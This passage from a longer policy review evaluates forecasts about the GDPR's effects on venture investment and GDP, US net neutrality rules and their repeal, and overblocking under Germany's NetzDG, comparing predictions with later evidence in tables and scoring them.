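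Later estimates were smaller. The final paper, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, used difference-in-differences to compare EU ventures with those in the United States and elsewhere. According to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the paper covered deals from January 2014 to April 2019 and found 26.1 percent fewer EU deals a month relative to the United States. The gap was 31 percent for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30 percent for those up to three years old. It was widest in the first six months and only partly lasted through the next six.

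*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to the end of 2019 and separated investors by location. Data Catalyst, an outside organisation, supported two of the four economists.

| Investors in EU ventures | Number of deals | Amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| American | −20.6% | −13.2% |
| European | −13.0% (not statistically significant) | −4.5% (not statistically significant) |

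These percentages measure something different from those in the 2018 draft, so the change cannot be entirely a correction. Still, someone who read only the 50 percent figure would not have expected a 13 percent fall among American investors and no clear fall among Europeans. Jia and colleagues also found that American and European investors were about 37 percent more likely to invest together, usually with the European investor leading the deal, which offset some of the decline.

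The comparison with the United States may overstate the effect. Jia and colleagues suggest that American investors moved money from EU ventures to others that the GDPR did not affect. If each side starts with 100 deals and ten move from Europe to America, Europe loses 10 percent of its deals but appears 18 percent behind, with 90 against 110. Some American ventures must also follow the GDPR, which pulls the estimate the other way.

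The timing is better evidence that the law had some effect. Deals fell far less after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 than after it began to apply in 2018, and the fall was larger for ventures that used the most data. Jia and colleagues point out that platforms such as Google and Facebook did not explain how they would comply until around the deadline, so small firms that depended on them could not work out their own costs earlier. The data stop in 2019, so they do not show whether investment later recovered.

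### Company profits

Two reviews cite Frey and Presidente (2024), a study of the profits and sales of firms exposed to the GDPR, but report different results from it. Decarolis and Firullo, whose review Amazon funded, report an average fall of 8 percent in profits and 2 percent in sales, mostly at smaller companies, with no significant effect on the largest technology firms. The CNIL, which enforces the GDPR in France, reports a fall of only 2.1 percent in the profits of technology firms and none in their sales. Each reviewer gives the figure that better suits its position, and the loss of profit is best treated as somewhere between 2 and 8 percent until the two accounts are reconciled.

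The CNIL adds that wages rose for compliance staff and that firms took out more patents on related technology. Gains for those employees and suppliers are costs to the companies that pay them, so profits alone do not measure the economy's overall loss.

### Why nobody has measured the effect on GDP

In a 2025 paper for an academic conference on the GDPR's economic effects, the CNIL described ECIPE's forecast as exploratory and unconfirmed. It concluded that the law's effect on GDP could not yet be assessed convincingly. The CNIL enforces the GDPR and so has an interest in that conclusion, but its reasons are good.

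Economists have no obvious counterfactual for measuring the GDPR's effect on the EU economy. The regulation began to apply in every member state on the same day, so no member state can serve as a comparison. Countries outside the EU are poor comparisons because many of their companies follow the GDPR and many of their governments have copied parts of it. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, cited by the CNIL, counted 144 countries with data protection laws in 2025, up from 120 in 2017.

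Adding up the existing studies would not give the GDPR's effect on the whole economy. Most cover online advertising and other digital businesses, which depend on personal data far more than a factory or a builder does, so applying their results to the whole economy would exaggerate the cost. Losses in one industry can also be gains in another, as when an advertiser moves its budget from a small tracking firm to Google. Economists have not studied how compliance costs affect prices, which a model of the whole economy would need, and they have hardly measured the benefits to individuals.

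The likely size of the effect makes it even harder to measure. A loss of 0.5 percent of GDP, spread over several years, would be undetectable against the pandemic recession, which began less than two years after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. It is similarly difficult to measure how the net neutrality rules affected broadband investment, where the sums are much smaller.

ECIPE's forecast that the GDPR would reduce trade is also disputed. In the mildest case, Bauer and colleagues expected EU services exports to the United States to fall by 0.6 to 1 percent. The CNIL cites Ferracane and van der Marel (2024), who found that conditions on data transfers reduce digital trade, but that having a comprehensive data protection law more than offsets the reduction, probably because customers trust the companies more.

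The evidence on firms makes ECIPE's highest figures hard to believe. Even on the more pessimistic account of Frey and Presidente's results, exposed companies lost about 2 percent of their sales. A GDP loss of 3.9 percent would mean that the whole economy, including businesses that barely use personal data, had lost nearly twice that share of its output. The sales figures leave out firms that never started because of the law, so this comparison suggests that ECIPE's highest figures are implausible but does not measure the actual loss.

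### How the forecasts score

None of these forecasts has a ratio between predicted and actual effects, because none includes a figure that anyone has been able to compare with an observed one.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECIPE, March 2013, compliance costs only | GDP 0.4% to 0.7% lower | No convincing estimate | Untestable |
| ECIPE, March 2013, transfers blocked | GDP 0.8% to 1.3% lower | The EU kept both transfer methods | Untestable, condition not met |
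| ECIPE, March 2013, right to be forgotten | GDP 1.5% to 3.9% lower | The EU enacted a narrower right and kept both transfer methods | Untestable, condition not met |
| Christensen and colleagues, February 2013 | 3% to 5% fewer firms in the worst-hit industry after five years | No study of that industry | Untestable |
| Campbell and colleagues, 2011 | Consent rules favour large firms over small and new ones | Concentration rose, briefly in most supplier markets and for longer in advertising, and new ventures lost more funding | Accurate on direction |

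Grading ECIPE's forecast as untestable is lenient. ECIPE did state in its summary that the predicted loss of 0.8 to 1.3 percent depended on blocked transfers, whereas Oliver Wyman left the condition on its forecast out of its headline. But ECIPE also wrote there that the results held even if the law came into force in its "most conservative form", and in that form the predicted loss was about half as large.

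Campbell and colleagues' forecast held up best, almost entirely because it predicted only a direction. It would have been equally right if concentration had risen by 1 percent or by 50, for a week or for ten years. The test was still harder than a coin toss, because small sites, young ventures and advertising suppliers all moved the way the theory implied, and there was a respectable argument for the opposite result. But a legislator in 2012 could not have learned from the forecast whether the harm to competition would be large enough to justify changing the law. The model itself predicts that the cost of consent keeps specialist firms out of a market, and no study has yet isolated how many stayed out for that reason.

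## Net neutrality: predictions about the rule and about its repeal

Unlike the GDPR, which has applied without interruption since 2018, the US net neutrality rules were repealed three years after they came into force, so forecasts can be checked in both directions. Economists predicted that the 2015 rules would cut investment in broadband networks. When the FCC repealed them, it expected investment to recover, while supporters of the rules warned of blocked websites, paid fast lanes and internet access sold in separate packages. There is only weak evidence that investment fell and then recovered, or that providers began to interfere with traffic once the repeal took effect in the summer of 2018.

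### Forecasts of lost investment

On 10 November 2014 President Obama publicly urged the FCC to put broadband under the telephone rules of Title II. The same month Hassett and Shapiro (2014), in *The Impact of Title II Regulation of Internet Providers*, predicted that a group of providers would invest $218.8 billion from 2015 to 2019 under the existing light regulation, and 12.8 to 20.8 percent less ($190.7 billion to $173.4 billion) under Title II. AT&T paid for the research.

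Their theory starts from the fact that a company cannot resell a buried cable. In their simplified example, a firm can spend $100 on a network today and earn $400 tomorrow, or nothing if a regulator makes it give the service away. If both outcomes are equally likely, investing today brings an expected profit of $100. Waiting a day and investing only if the regulator does not intervene brings a $300 profit half the time, for an expected profit of $150. The firm therefore waits and invests nothing today, even though investing today would be profitable on average. The example explains a delay in investment, which ends once the firm knows the rules.

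To turn this into a forecast, Hassett and Shapiro had to estimate how much Title II had already held back spending on telephone networks. Company accounts do not separate wireline spending under Title II from other wireline spending, so they used wireless spending, which had grown quickly under light regulation, as a guide. They counted the part of a firm's wireline spending that moved with its wireless spending as unconstrained, and the rest as constrained. But demand for mobile data was soaring in those years, so weaker spending on old telephone lines may be poor evidence of regulation's effect. Next TV's *Title II's Economic Impact Could Cut ISP Investment by 21%, Academics Contend* gives a wider range for their results, from about 5.5 to 20.8 percent.

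The FCC's order differed from the rule they had modelled. It also covered mobile broadband, which they had said would increase the damage, but it ruled out general price regulation, one of their main concerns.

The easiest forecast to score came after the FCC's vote. *Three Ways The FCC's Open Internet Order Will Harm Innovation* (Singer 2015), a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute think tank, predicted that capital spending would fall by 5 to 13 percent, or $4 billion to $10 billion a year, from about $76 billion in 2014. A newspaper version, *How the FCC Will Wreck the Internet* (Singer 2015), predicted a fall of 5 to 12 percent a year relative to 2014 if the courts upheld the order, which a federal appeals court did in 2016.

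Both ends of the range come from the years before 2005, when Title II covered the telephone companies' broadband but not the cable companies'. For the low end, Singer used difference-in-differences to compare the growth in the two groups' annual spending between 1996 and 2008, which was $9.2 billion for cable companies and $8.2 billion for telephone companies. The $1 billion difference equals 5.5 percent of what telephone companies spent in 1996, but only 3.7 percent of what they would have spent in 2008 if their spending had grown by as much as cable's. For the high end, Singer compared the large regional telephone companies' average spending in the four years up to 2005 ($19.5 billion) with the next four ($22.0 billion), which was 12.8 percent higher.

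Singer showed that this result depended on the years chosen, and acknowledged that "many stories can be told". Adding one year at each end turns the rise into a fall, from $22.8 billion to $21.3 billion. Adding 1999 and 2000, when telecoms companies overbuilt in the dot-com boom, makes the removal of Title II look disastrous for investment. The FCC's chairman had used a similarly long window to claim that carriers invested 55 percent more under Title II. The older regime also differed from the 2015 order in forcing telephone companies to share their lines with rivals at regulated prices.

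Some of the forecasts were assumptions multiplied by market sizes. Singer assumed that the ban on paid priority would prevent 5 percent of telemedicine transactions, and so estimated the cost at nearly $100 million a year by 2019. According to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Consumer Bills Could Soar Under Title II* (2014), Singer and the economist Robert Litan expected new fees of close to $90 a year on each customer's bill. That included $17 in federal fees, which the FCC's order did not impose.

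### What providers spent

The industry's total spending fell by less than 1 percent in 2015, although early figures had seemed to confirm the warnings. That October, Shapiro (2015) told a congressional committee that spending by wireline and wireless providers had fallen 8 percent between the first half of 2014 and the first half of 2015, and called the decline extraordinary.

That total comes from USTelecom, the providers' trade body. Hooton, in *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate* (2019), sets out its annual figures:

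| Year | Capital spending, $ billion | Change from 2014 | Federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 78.0 | | A court struck down most of an earlier, weaker set in January |
| 2015 | 77.5 | −0.6% | In force from June |
| 2016 | 74.8 | −4.1% | In force |
| 2017 | 76.3 | −2.2% | In force, with the vote to repeal in December |

From 2015 to 2017, spending averaged $1.8 billion (2.3 percent) less than in 2014. Singer forecast a drop 2.2 to 5.6 times as large. The forecast came closest in 2016, when the drop of $3.2 billion nearly reached the low end of the range.

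Hassett and Shapiro forecast how far spending would fall below a rising baseline, so a small drop in actual spending does not refute them. But if their percentages had held for the whole industry, providers would have spent $87 billion to $96 billion a year without the rules, 12 to 23 percent more than in 2014. The largest providers' spending just after the repeal does not suggest that the rules had been holding back that much.

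Groups on each side made their own counts from company accounts. The Free State Foundation (2017), a think tank that opposed the rules, found a larger fall than the trade body did and cited a similar result by Singer. Free Press, a campaign group that supported the rules, found a rise.

| Companies counted | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Whole industry, by USTelecom | 2016 with 2014 | −4.1% |
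| Twelve providers, by Singer | 2016 with 2014 | −5.6% |
| Thirteen providers, by the Free State Foundation | 2016 with 2014 | −7.0% |
| Publicly traded providers, by Free Press | Two years after the order with two years before | +5.3% |

Free Press's use of two-year totals explains part of the gap, because a single low year like 2016 affects a two-year total less. AT&T explains much of the rest. Hooton calculated that AT&T alone accounted for 93 percent of the fall in Singer's sample, and only after Singer had left out some of the company's spending. None of these counts is an estimate of what providers would have spent without the rules.

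### Why the studies disagree

Economists who tried to estimate what would have happened otherwise got results ranging from no effect to a loss of almost half. Most of the spread comes from differences in what they measured, when they assumed the effect began, and which group they used for comparison.

| Study | Measure | Start of the effect | Comparison group | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2018 | Investment in telecoms and broadcasting | 2010 | Five other US industries | −20% |
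| FCC staff, 2024, repeating Ford's study | The same, with revised data | 2010 | The same five | −6.2%, not statistically significant |
| Ford, 2024 | The same revised data | 2010 | Five new industries, or a weighted mix | −17% or −13% |
| Hooton, 2019 | Capital spending incurred but not yet paid | 2010 and 2015, tested separately | Other US companies | No detectable effect |
| Study of 32 OECD countries | New fibre connections | When each country adopted rules | Countries without rules | −45% |

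The most influential estimate came from George Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center think tank. According to the Benton Institute's *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment*, he calculated in 2017 that the United States had missed out on $150 billion to $200 billion of telecoms investment between 2011 and 2015. He dated the effect from 2010, when the FCC first proposed to use Title II, reasoning that the threat was enough to deter investment.

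After the government revised the underlying data, the FCC (2024) reran Ford's model in the order that restored the rules. The estimated loss shrank from about 20 percent to 6.2 percent, which could be due to chance. One of Ford's comparison industries was transport and warehousing, which grew rapidly with online shopping after 2010 and so made telecoms look worse. Without that industry, the estimated loss was 2.7 percent, and chance alone would produce a loss at least that large about 71 percent of the time. The FCC also pointed out that only 2,201 of the nearly 125,000 businesses in the data were broadband providers, and that the rest included film and video producers.

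Ford (2024), in *In Response to the FCC…*, replied that new data require a new comparison group, chose one, and again found a large loss. The FCC objected that researchers should not replace a comparison group just because it no longer produces the expected result, and that the figures from before 2010 had barely changed. The criticism is fair, though the FCC was defending its own order.

The timing is a more serious problem. In one of Ford's models, telecoms investment was already 24 percent below expectation in 2014, the year before the FCC adopted Title II. When Ford extended the data to 2022, four years after repeal, the average loss grew. If the threat of Title II had caused the gap, repeal should have narrowed it, unless investors expected the rules to return. The gap could just as well reflect other differences between telecoms and the comparison industries.

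Hooton used company filings from 2009 to 2018, covering periods before, during and after the 2015 rules. He measured spending that firms had incurred but not yet paid for, arguing that it reflects new decisions, while ordinary capital spending reflects plans made years earlier. Using a difference-in-differences method, he estimated that the 2015 rules reduced this spending by $4.4 million per firm per quarter, but the estimate was far from statistically significant, and he concluded that the rules had no impact.

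That conclusion is too strong for the data. Telecoms firms supplied only 270 of the 8,913 observations, about seven a quarter. The standard error of the estimate was $47.9 million, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about $98 million to a rise of about $90 million, and the average telecoms observation was only $61 million. Even the top of Singer's range would have been a fall of about $8 million, too small for the study to detect. The measure also depends on how quickly a firm pays its suppliers. An earlier study by Hooton for the Internet Association, a trade group of internet companies, compared the United States with other OECD countries and also found no effect. But its international telecoms figures after 2013 were projections from earlier trends, so that comparison could not have revealed an effect of the 2015 rules.

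A study of 32 OECD countries from 2003 to 2019 estimated that net neutrality rules reduced fibre investment by 45 percent. The FCC called this implausibly large and suggested another explanation. Japan and South Korea adopted rules around 2010, when fibre already carried 58 percent and 55 percent of their broadband subscriptions, so they could not match the growth rate of a country starting from almost nothing. The study's one estimator that corrected for a known statistical bias showed no significant effect. The 45 percent figure therefore has little support, though this does not show that the rules are harmless to investment.

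### The promised recovery

In *Statistical Negligence in Title II Impact Analysis*, Ford (2019) says that in repealing the rules, the FCC relied heavily on the argument that they had reduced investment, which came mostly from Phoenix Center research. The FCC warned in its repeal order that before-and-after comparisons were only suggestive, but used them to support its forecast that repeal would increase investment.

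The four biggest internet providers invested $56.9 billion in 2018, only slightly less than the $57.1 billion they invested the year before, according to Meyer (2019) in *Internet Providers Are Investing Less Despite Net Neutrality's Death*. With Sprint included, total investment rose by nearly 2 percent, because Sprint, a smaller company, raised its spending from $2.5 billion to $3.8 billion. Sprint said the increase had nothing to do with net neutrality. The repeal was in force for only half of 2018, so neither total is strong evidence of its effect.

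Supporters of the rules also misread the numbers. Sohn (2018), a former adviser to the FCC chairman who introduced the 2015 rules, wrote on the first anniversary of the repeal vote that investment had "skyrocketed" between 2015 and 2017. By USTelecom's figures, it fell from $77.5 billion to $76.3 billion over that period. Ford, by contrast, responded to a small rise in 2017 by estimating that investment was still at least $24 billion below what it could have been, as Next TV's *Phoenix Center* reported.

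Investment did rise later. In 2024 the FCC attributed this to mobile carriers having mostly finished building their 4G networks by 2016 and 2017 and started on 5G in 2018. That would explain both the dip under the rules and the recovery after them. It is the most convincing explanation available for the wireless figures, although it does not rule out a small effect of regulation.

Prices and speeds also moved as the FCC had promised. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* (2024) reported that fixed broadband speeds had risen 430 percent since 2017 and that real prices for internet service had fallen about 9 percent since the start of 2018. But speeds were rising anyway, as Rosston had warned, so these figures cannot show that the repeal caused the gains.

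### What happened to traffic

Carr, a Republican member of the FCC who opposed the rules, also collected warnings that repeal would be "the end of the Internet as we know it", that users would get the internet "one word at a time", and that consumers would have to pay to reach websites. "None of it happened," he wrote. He chose extreme claims and did not say who had made them or when, but he was right that they had not come true. Supporters of the rules did not report otherwise. Sohn's list of broken promises includes no blocked website and no provider that charged websites for faster delivery.

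In September 2018 researchers at Northeastern University and the University of Massachusetts Amherst published measurements showing that all four national mobile carriers throttled video services such as Netflix and YouTube. Sohn suspected that the purpose was to push customers towards more expensive plans, and predicted that the practice would spread as high-resolution video became more common. Carr's statement that there had been "no credible allegations" of providers making the internet less open since 2017 is hard to reconcile with this study. But the study appeared only three months after the repeal took effect, and Sohn cites no comparable measurement from the years under the rules, so the study does not show that repeal caused the throttling.

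In Sohn's other example, Verizon slowed the Santa Clara County fire department's connection while crews fought the largest wildfire California had recorded. The department ended up paying more than twice as much for its service. This was a serious failure, but the 2015 ban on throttling applied to slowing particular content, and Verizon had slowed the whole connection. Sohn's stronger point was that after the repeal the department had no agency to complain to.

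Zero-rating, in which a provider does not count certain content against a customer's data allowance, existed both under the rules and after their repeal. The 2015 order let the FCC judge each plan rather than banning the practice. Singer predicted that uncertainty about the FCC's decisions would deter such plans and cost poorer households $188 million a year. He assumed that a quarter of 9.5 million potential subscribers would otherwise have received a 15 percent discount on a $44 monthly bill, and he described the one-quarter share as hypothetical. Sohn, by contrast, feared that repeal would let AT&T favour the video services it owned.

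### State laws and the expected return of the rules

Defenders of the warnings say so little changed because states passed their own rules and providers, expecting the federal ones to come back, behaved as if the rules still applied.

State laws could explain why providers held back during only part of the period after the repeal. California passed its law in 2018, but the Justice Department sued, and the state did not start enforcing the law until 2021. For more than two and a half years after the repeal, providers could have tried out fast lanes in the most populous state without breaking an enforceable rule. After enforcement began, AT&T announced in March 2021 that it would stop exempting sponsored services from customers' data limits, both inside and outside California, citing the state's law. This nationwide change supports the idea that state laws held providers back from 2021 onwards.

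The expectation that the rules would return could have restrained providers earlier. In early 2019 the telecoms analyst Craig Moffett said that the repeal was a poor basis for long-term investment decisions because of legal and political volatility. Meyer, who reported the remark, thought it nearly certain that the FCC would restore the rules if Democrats won the next presidential election, and Sohn expected them back "within the next several years". A provider that built a business on paid fast lanes might have had to dismantle it after one election.

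This explanation is plausible, but nobody could test it while the expectation lasted. If providers discounted the repeal because they thought it temporary, they may have discounted the 2015 rules for the same reason. In that case, the absence of a collapse in investment is as uninformative about the rules as the absence of fast lanes is about the repeal.

### The rules return and fall

In October 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the repeal but rejected the FCC's blanket ban on state rules. The Democrats won the 2020 election, and the FCC voted to restore the federal rules on 25 April 2024. The order was due to take effect on 22 July (GAO, 2024). The FCC predicted that its approach was "unlikely to reduce, and would likely promote, overall investment and innovation". Carr predicted that the courts would strike down the order because Congress had never clearly given the FCC so much power.

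Carr was right about the result. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the rules that summer and struck them down in January 2025 (*In re MCP No. 185*). Between the vote and the ruling, the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute itself. It decided that broadband is an "information service", which the FCC cannot regulate under Title II. Free Press asked all the court's judges to rehear the case in its *Intervenors' Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, but the ruling stood.

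The 2024 rules never took effect, so no forecast of their effects can be tested. Little evidence has appeared about the period since the ruling. The Free State Foundation noted in 2025 that FirstNet, a mobile network that AT&T runs for emergency services, had grown to 7.1 million connections, and that Verizon and T-Mobile offered competing services. These services are the closest thing to fast lanes that the Foundation describes, but police and fire departments buy them for their own staff, whereas campaigners feared that websites would pay to reach the public faster than their rivals.

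### Scoring forecasts about a rule that keeps changing

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassett and Shapiro, November 2014 | Investment 12.8% to 20.8% lower over 2015–2019 | The rules lasted three of the five years | Untestable |
| Singer, May 2015 | Spending $4 billion to $10 billion a year below 2014 | On average $1.8 billion below in 2015–2017 | Right direction but wrong size |
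| FCC, 2015 | Investment continues to flourish under the rules | No agreed measure or counterfactual | Untestable |
| FCC, December 2017 | Repeal brings more investment | Flat in 2018, then higher as 5G building began | Untestable |
| Warnings quoted by Carr | Consumers pay to reach websites | They did not | Wrong |
| Sohn, December 2018 | Rules return within several years | The FCC voted for them, but they never applied | Accurate on the vote, wrong on the rules |
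| Carr, April 2024 | The restored rules fail in court | They did | Accurate |

Singer's forecast can be graded firmly only because he defined it against actual spending in 2014. It would be untestable too if it were graded against what providers would have spent without the rules, the kind of comparison the other sections make where they can.

Most of the forecasters assumed that the rule would last. Networks last for decades, so what matters to an investor is the share of that time during which the rule is likely to apply. Suppose that a permanent rule would cut investment by 10 percent, and that investors already expect some version of it to apply for 40 percent of a network's life. If the FCC's vote raises that share to 60 percent, investment falls by only 2 percent:

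observed fall = effect of a permanent rule × change in the expected share of time = 10% × (60% − 40%) = 2%

These figures are invented, but a 2 percent fall is close to what happened. A nearly harmless rule that everyone expected to be permanent would produce the same fall. Spending data alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so a forecaster who wants a fair test has to state how long the rule is supposed to last and what investors believed beforehand.

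### Whether the rule ever mattered

A simpler reading is that net neutrality rules made little difference in either direction. Investors seem to have thought so, since a study of share prices found that the 2015 decision had almost no impact apart from a brief fall in the shares of a few cable companies. Sprint's chief technology officer said that a light version of Title II would not harm the company's investment in mobile broadband. Economic theory did not clearly predict harm either. The FCC cites a model by Choi and Kim in which a provider that can sell priority has a reason to keep its network congested, since priority is worth less on a fast network. In another model, by Economides and Hermalin, however, a ban on selling priority lowers investment.

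This reading fits the evidence on investment best. The largest recorded fall in the industry's total investment was about 4 percent, and the 4G cycle is a good explanation for part of it. The results of studies that found much larger effects depend on their choice of comparison group.

The case is weaker for traffic, because the United States has hardly ever been without a rule, a state law or a serious threat of one. The FCC issued a policy statement in 2005 and binding rules in 2010, and it was openly preparing replacements between the court's decision of January 2014 and the new rules of 2015. Providers that followed net neutrality in those years may have had no wish to break with it, or may have wanted to avoid giving the regulator an argument for new rules. In 2021, at least one provider, AT&T, changed its policy because of a rule.

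The Sixth Circuit's ruling allows a better test of the 2017 warnings about repeal. An FCC under a new president can no longer restore the rules by a vote unless Congress changes the law or the Supreme Court disagrees, so the threat of federal regulation is much weaker than at any time since 2010. If that threat restrained providers, paid priority and favouritism should start to appear first in states without their own net neutrality laws. If they do not appear there over the next several years, the warnings will look wrong about the effects of repeal, and not only about their timing.

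## Predicted removal of lawful speech

Critics of NetzDG and FOSTA predicted that platforms would delete lawful posts to avoid legal trouble, a practice known as overblocking. Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann (2018) point out in *NetzDG-Berichte* that platforms faced heavy fines under NetzDG for removing too little but no legal consequence for removing too much.

Suppose a moderator thinks a reported post has a probability p of being unlawful. Leaving up an unlawful post costs the platform F on average, and deleting a lawful one costs it C. Deleting is the cheaper choice when

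p × F > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + F)

If deleting a lawful post costs a platform as much as leaving up an unlawful one, the platform deletes posts that are more likely than not to be unlawful. If leaving up an unlawful post costs nine times as much, the platform deletes any post with more than a one in ten chance of being unlawful, and most of the extra posts it removes are lawful. If deleting a lawful post costs nothing, the platform deletes every post that might be unlawful.

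In practice, deleting lawful posts has a cost. Heiko Maas, the justice minister behind NetzDG, argued in May 2017 that networks earn money from every post and would lose users if they kept deleting lawful ones. Martin Eifert, a law professor whom the ministry later commissioned to evaluate the act, saw a small bias toward deletion. In *Evaluation des NetzDG*, he explains that an unlawful post left up can attract public criticism at any time, while a wrongful deletion becomes known only if the author protests. So they disagreed about whether networks lose more by deleting lawful posts or by leaving unlawful ones up, which nobody outside the companies could measure.

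### What the critics of NetzDG said would happen

Petra Sitte's forecast that most networks would err on the side of deletion was among the milder ones. The internet industry association eco said that the rigid 24-hour deadline would encourage indiscriminate deletion. A March 2017 article on the news site netzpolitik.org predicted an "orgy of deletion" that would also hit a lot of legal content. David Kaye, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that social media companies would not be able to examine a post's context as closely as is often needed to judge it.

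*An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* (Tworek and Leerssen, 2019) sets out the critics' argument most fully. Judging a complaint takes knowledge of German and German law, and sometimes an investigation, so short deadlines and large fines would give platforms a strong incentive "simply to comply with most complaints", whatever their merits. The critics it lists include the Global Network Initiative, which Google and Facebook help to fund. Human Rights Watch's well-known remark that the law turned companies into "overzealous censors" barely counts as a forecast, because it dates from February 2018, when the law already applied.

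The critics predicted that platforms would grant most complaints and that they would delete lawful posts they would otherwise have left up. Anyone can check the first prediction against the platforms' reports, but the second is much harder to check. None of the critics gave a number, and the earliest warnings were about the stricter draft.

### Platforms rejected most complaints

The first incidents seemed to confirm the fears. On 1 January 2018, Twitter and Facebook took down a post about Muslims by Beatrix von Storch, a politician in the far-right AfD. Twitter then suspended the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic* for mocking the post. But *Germany's NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018) found no further press reports of dubious deletions over the following months.

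Their study, for the Brussels think tank CEPS, used the reports the platforms published that July. Facebook had removed 21.2 percent of the items reported to it under the act, and Twitter had acted on 10.8 percent of complaints. Echikson and Knodt concluded that NetzDG had not pushed platforms into removing posts before assessing them. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist material online, supported the research, and Knodt worked on its behalf. That might have inclined them to worry more about posts that stayed up than about removals, but the removal rates come from the companies.

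Later rates were similar, based on the figures in *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (2021), the German federal government's answer to questions from members of parliament.

| Half-year | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter | Share of YouTube's removals made under NetzDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2018 | 21.2% | 27.1% | 10.8% | 27.7% |
| Second half of 2018 | 35.2% | 21.8% | 9.0% | 23.6% |
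| First half of 2019 | 33.2% | 23.4% | 9.4% | 17.5% |
| Second half of 2019 | 24.4% | 25.9% | 16.3% | 5.2% |
| First half of 2020 | 38.2% | 23.4% | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Second half of 2020 | 29.0% | 22.7% | 14.6% | 2.5% |

Facebook and YouTube count items and Twitter counts complaints, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but none of the three ever removed as much as 40 percent of what users reported. Some smaller services did remove most of it. Reddit deleted 110 of 173 items in the first half of 2019, and the music site SoundCloud acted on 103 of 106 complaints in 2018. Both handled far fewer reports than Twitter, which received hundreds of thousands of complaints. The prediction that platforms would grant most complaints was wrong for the networks the law mainly targeted.

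### Why removal rates cannot settle the question

A low removal rate does not rule out overblocking, because the rate also depends on how many of the reported posts are unlawful. For example, users might report 1,000 posts to a platform, 100 of them unlawful, and the platform might delete 90 of those and 60 lawful ones. Its removal rate would be only 15 percent, but 40 percent of the posts it deleted would be lawful. Another platform might receive reports of 1,000 posts, 600 of them unlawful, and delete 550 of those and no lawful ones. Its removal rate would be 55 percent, with no overblocking.

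To tell these cases apart, lawyers would have to judge a sample of deleted posts one by one. Nobody did this for NetzDG, although the act required networks to keep deleted posts for ten weeks as evidence and to document how they handled complaints. Eifert notes that the agency hired to monitor complaint procedures had no legal power to demand these records.

Platforms also made most deletions under their own rules. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt 2019) describes how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter each checked a reported post against their own rules first, and against German criminal law only if it passed. A post that broke the platform's rules was removed worldwide, while one that broke only German law could be blocked in Germany alone. In the second half of 2020, YouTube deleted 73,477 reported items, only 1,865 of them under NetzDG. A platform may ban lawful content such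 as nudity, so deleting a lawful post under its own rules is overblocking only if the platform would have left the post up without the threat of a fine.

Reported posts are also a small part of what platforms delete. *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung* (Liesching, Funke et al., 2021) cites Facebook's statement that it removed over 36 million items in the third quarter of 2020, 98.2 percent of them before any user complained. If fear of German fines made Facebook's filters stricter, the effect would appear in those early removals and not in the NetzDG reports.

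Facebook's reported complaints are an unrepresentative sample because it counted only those made through its NetzDG form. Users could reach the form only through a separate link near the company's legal information, and the form warned them that false statements could be punishable. Heldt concludes that the first reports contained too little information to be a basis for revising the law.

Each side could therefore find support in the same numbers. Gollatz and colleagues describe the reactions in the summer of 2018. Gerd Billen, a state secretary at the justice ministry, was satisfied that the law was working as intended, and the governing Christian Democrats saw no evidence of overblocking. A Google spokesperson thought the concerns about overblocking were justified, because the law demanded speed where careful consideration was needed. Christian Mihr of Reporters Without Borders said that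 only an independent body could recognise overblocking. Mihr's argument was the strongest, since the dispute was about what the figures could show. By the following spring, Tworek and Leerssen saw little sign that the reports had changed anyone's mind.

### Two evaluations with different answers

Eifert's evaluation, finished in early 2020, could not reach a clear judgment on overblocking, because that would have required a full review of individual decisions and there was no material for one. Eifert relied instead on the act's incentives and on questionnaires to platforms, lawyers, campaign groups and prosecutors. Most respondents thought the feared overblocking had not happened. Eifert called the assumption of systematic overblocking "mere speculation" without such a review, and implausible because neither the press nor those affected had reported it.

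Both reasons have limits. People may not know why their post has disappeared, and few will go to a newspaper over a deleted comment. On incentives, Eifert argued that platforms could also be fined for systematically deleting too much. However, the ministry's guidelines on fines discussed only failures to delete, and legal scholars disagreed about whether the act covered excessive deletion. Eifert also thought it plausible that the threat of fines encouraged platforms to delete more under their own rules, but could not investigate this further.

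In 2021 the German government told parliament that the evaluation had found no indications of overblocking. This was misleading, because the evaluation lacked the data to show whether overblocking had occurred. The government also said that the platforms' rejection of most complaints disproved the fear of quasi-automatic deletion, which is a fair point.

Nobody commissioned the study by Liesching and colleagues, a group led by a media law professor in Leipzig. Liesching had already criticised the act in a legal commentary, while Eifert had written in favour of its general approach, so neither came to the subject without a view. Liesching's group also lacked access to deleted posts and looked for indirect signs:

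- Platforms carried out about 80 to 95 percent of removals within 24 hours, although the law allowed a week for difficult cases.
- In the second half of 2020 YouTube referred eight cases to the independent review body that the act provided for, Facebook referred one and Twitter none.
- In the same period YouTube asked 58 authors for their side of the story and Facebook asked two.
- Removals under the platforms' own rules increasingly replaced removals under NetzDG.

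They concluded that the fines and deadlines had helped push platforms to delete posts under the platforms' own terms, a shift they call a flight into deletions. They argue that a platform with broad rules can delete a doubtful post without deciding whether it is a crime, and so avoid a dispute with the authorities.

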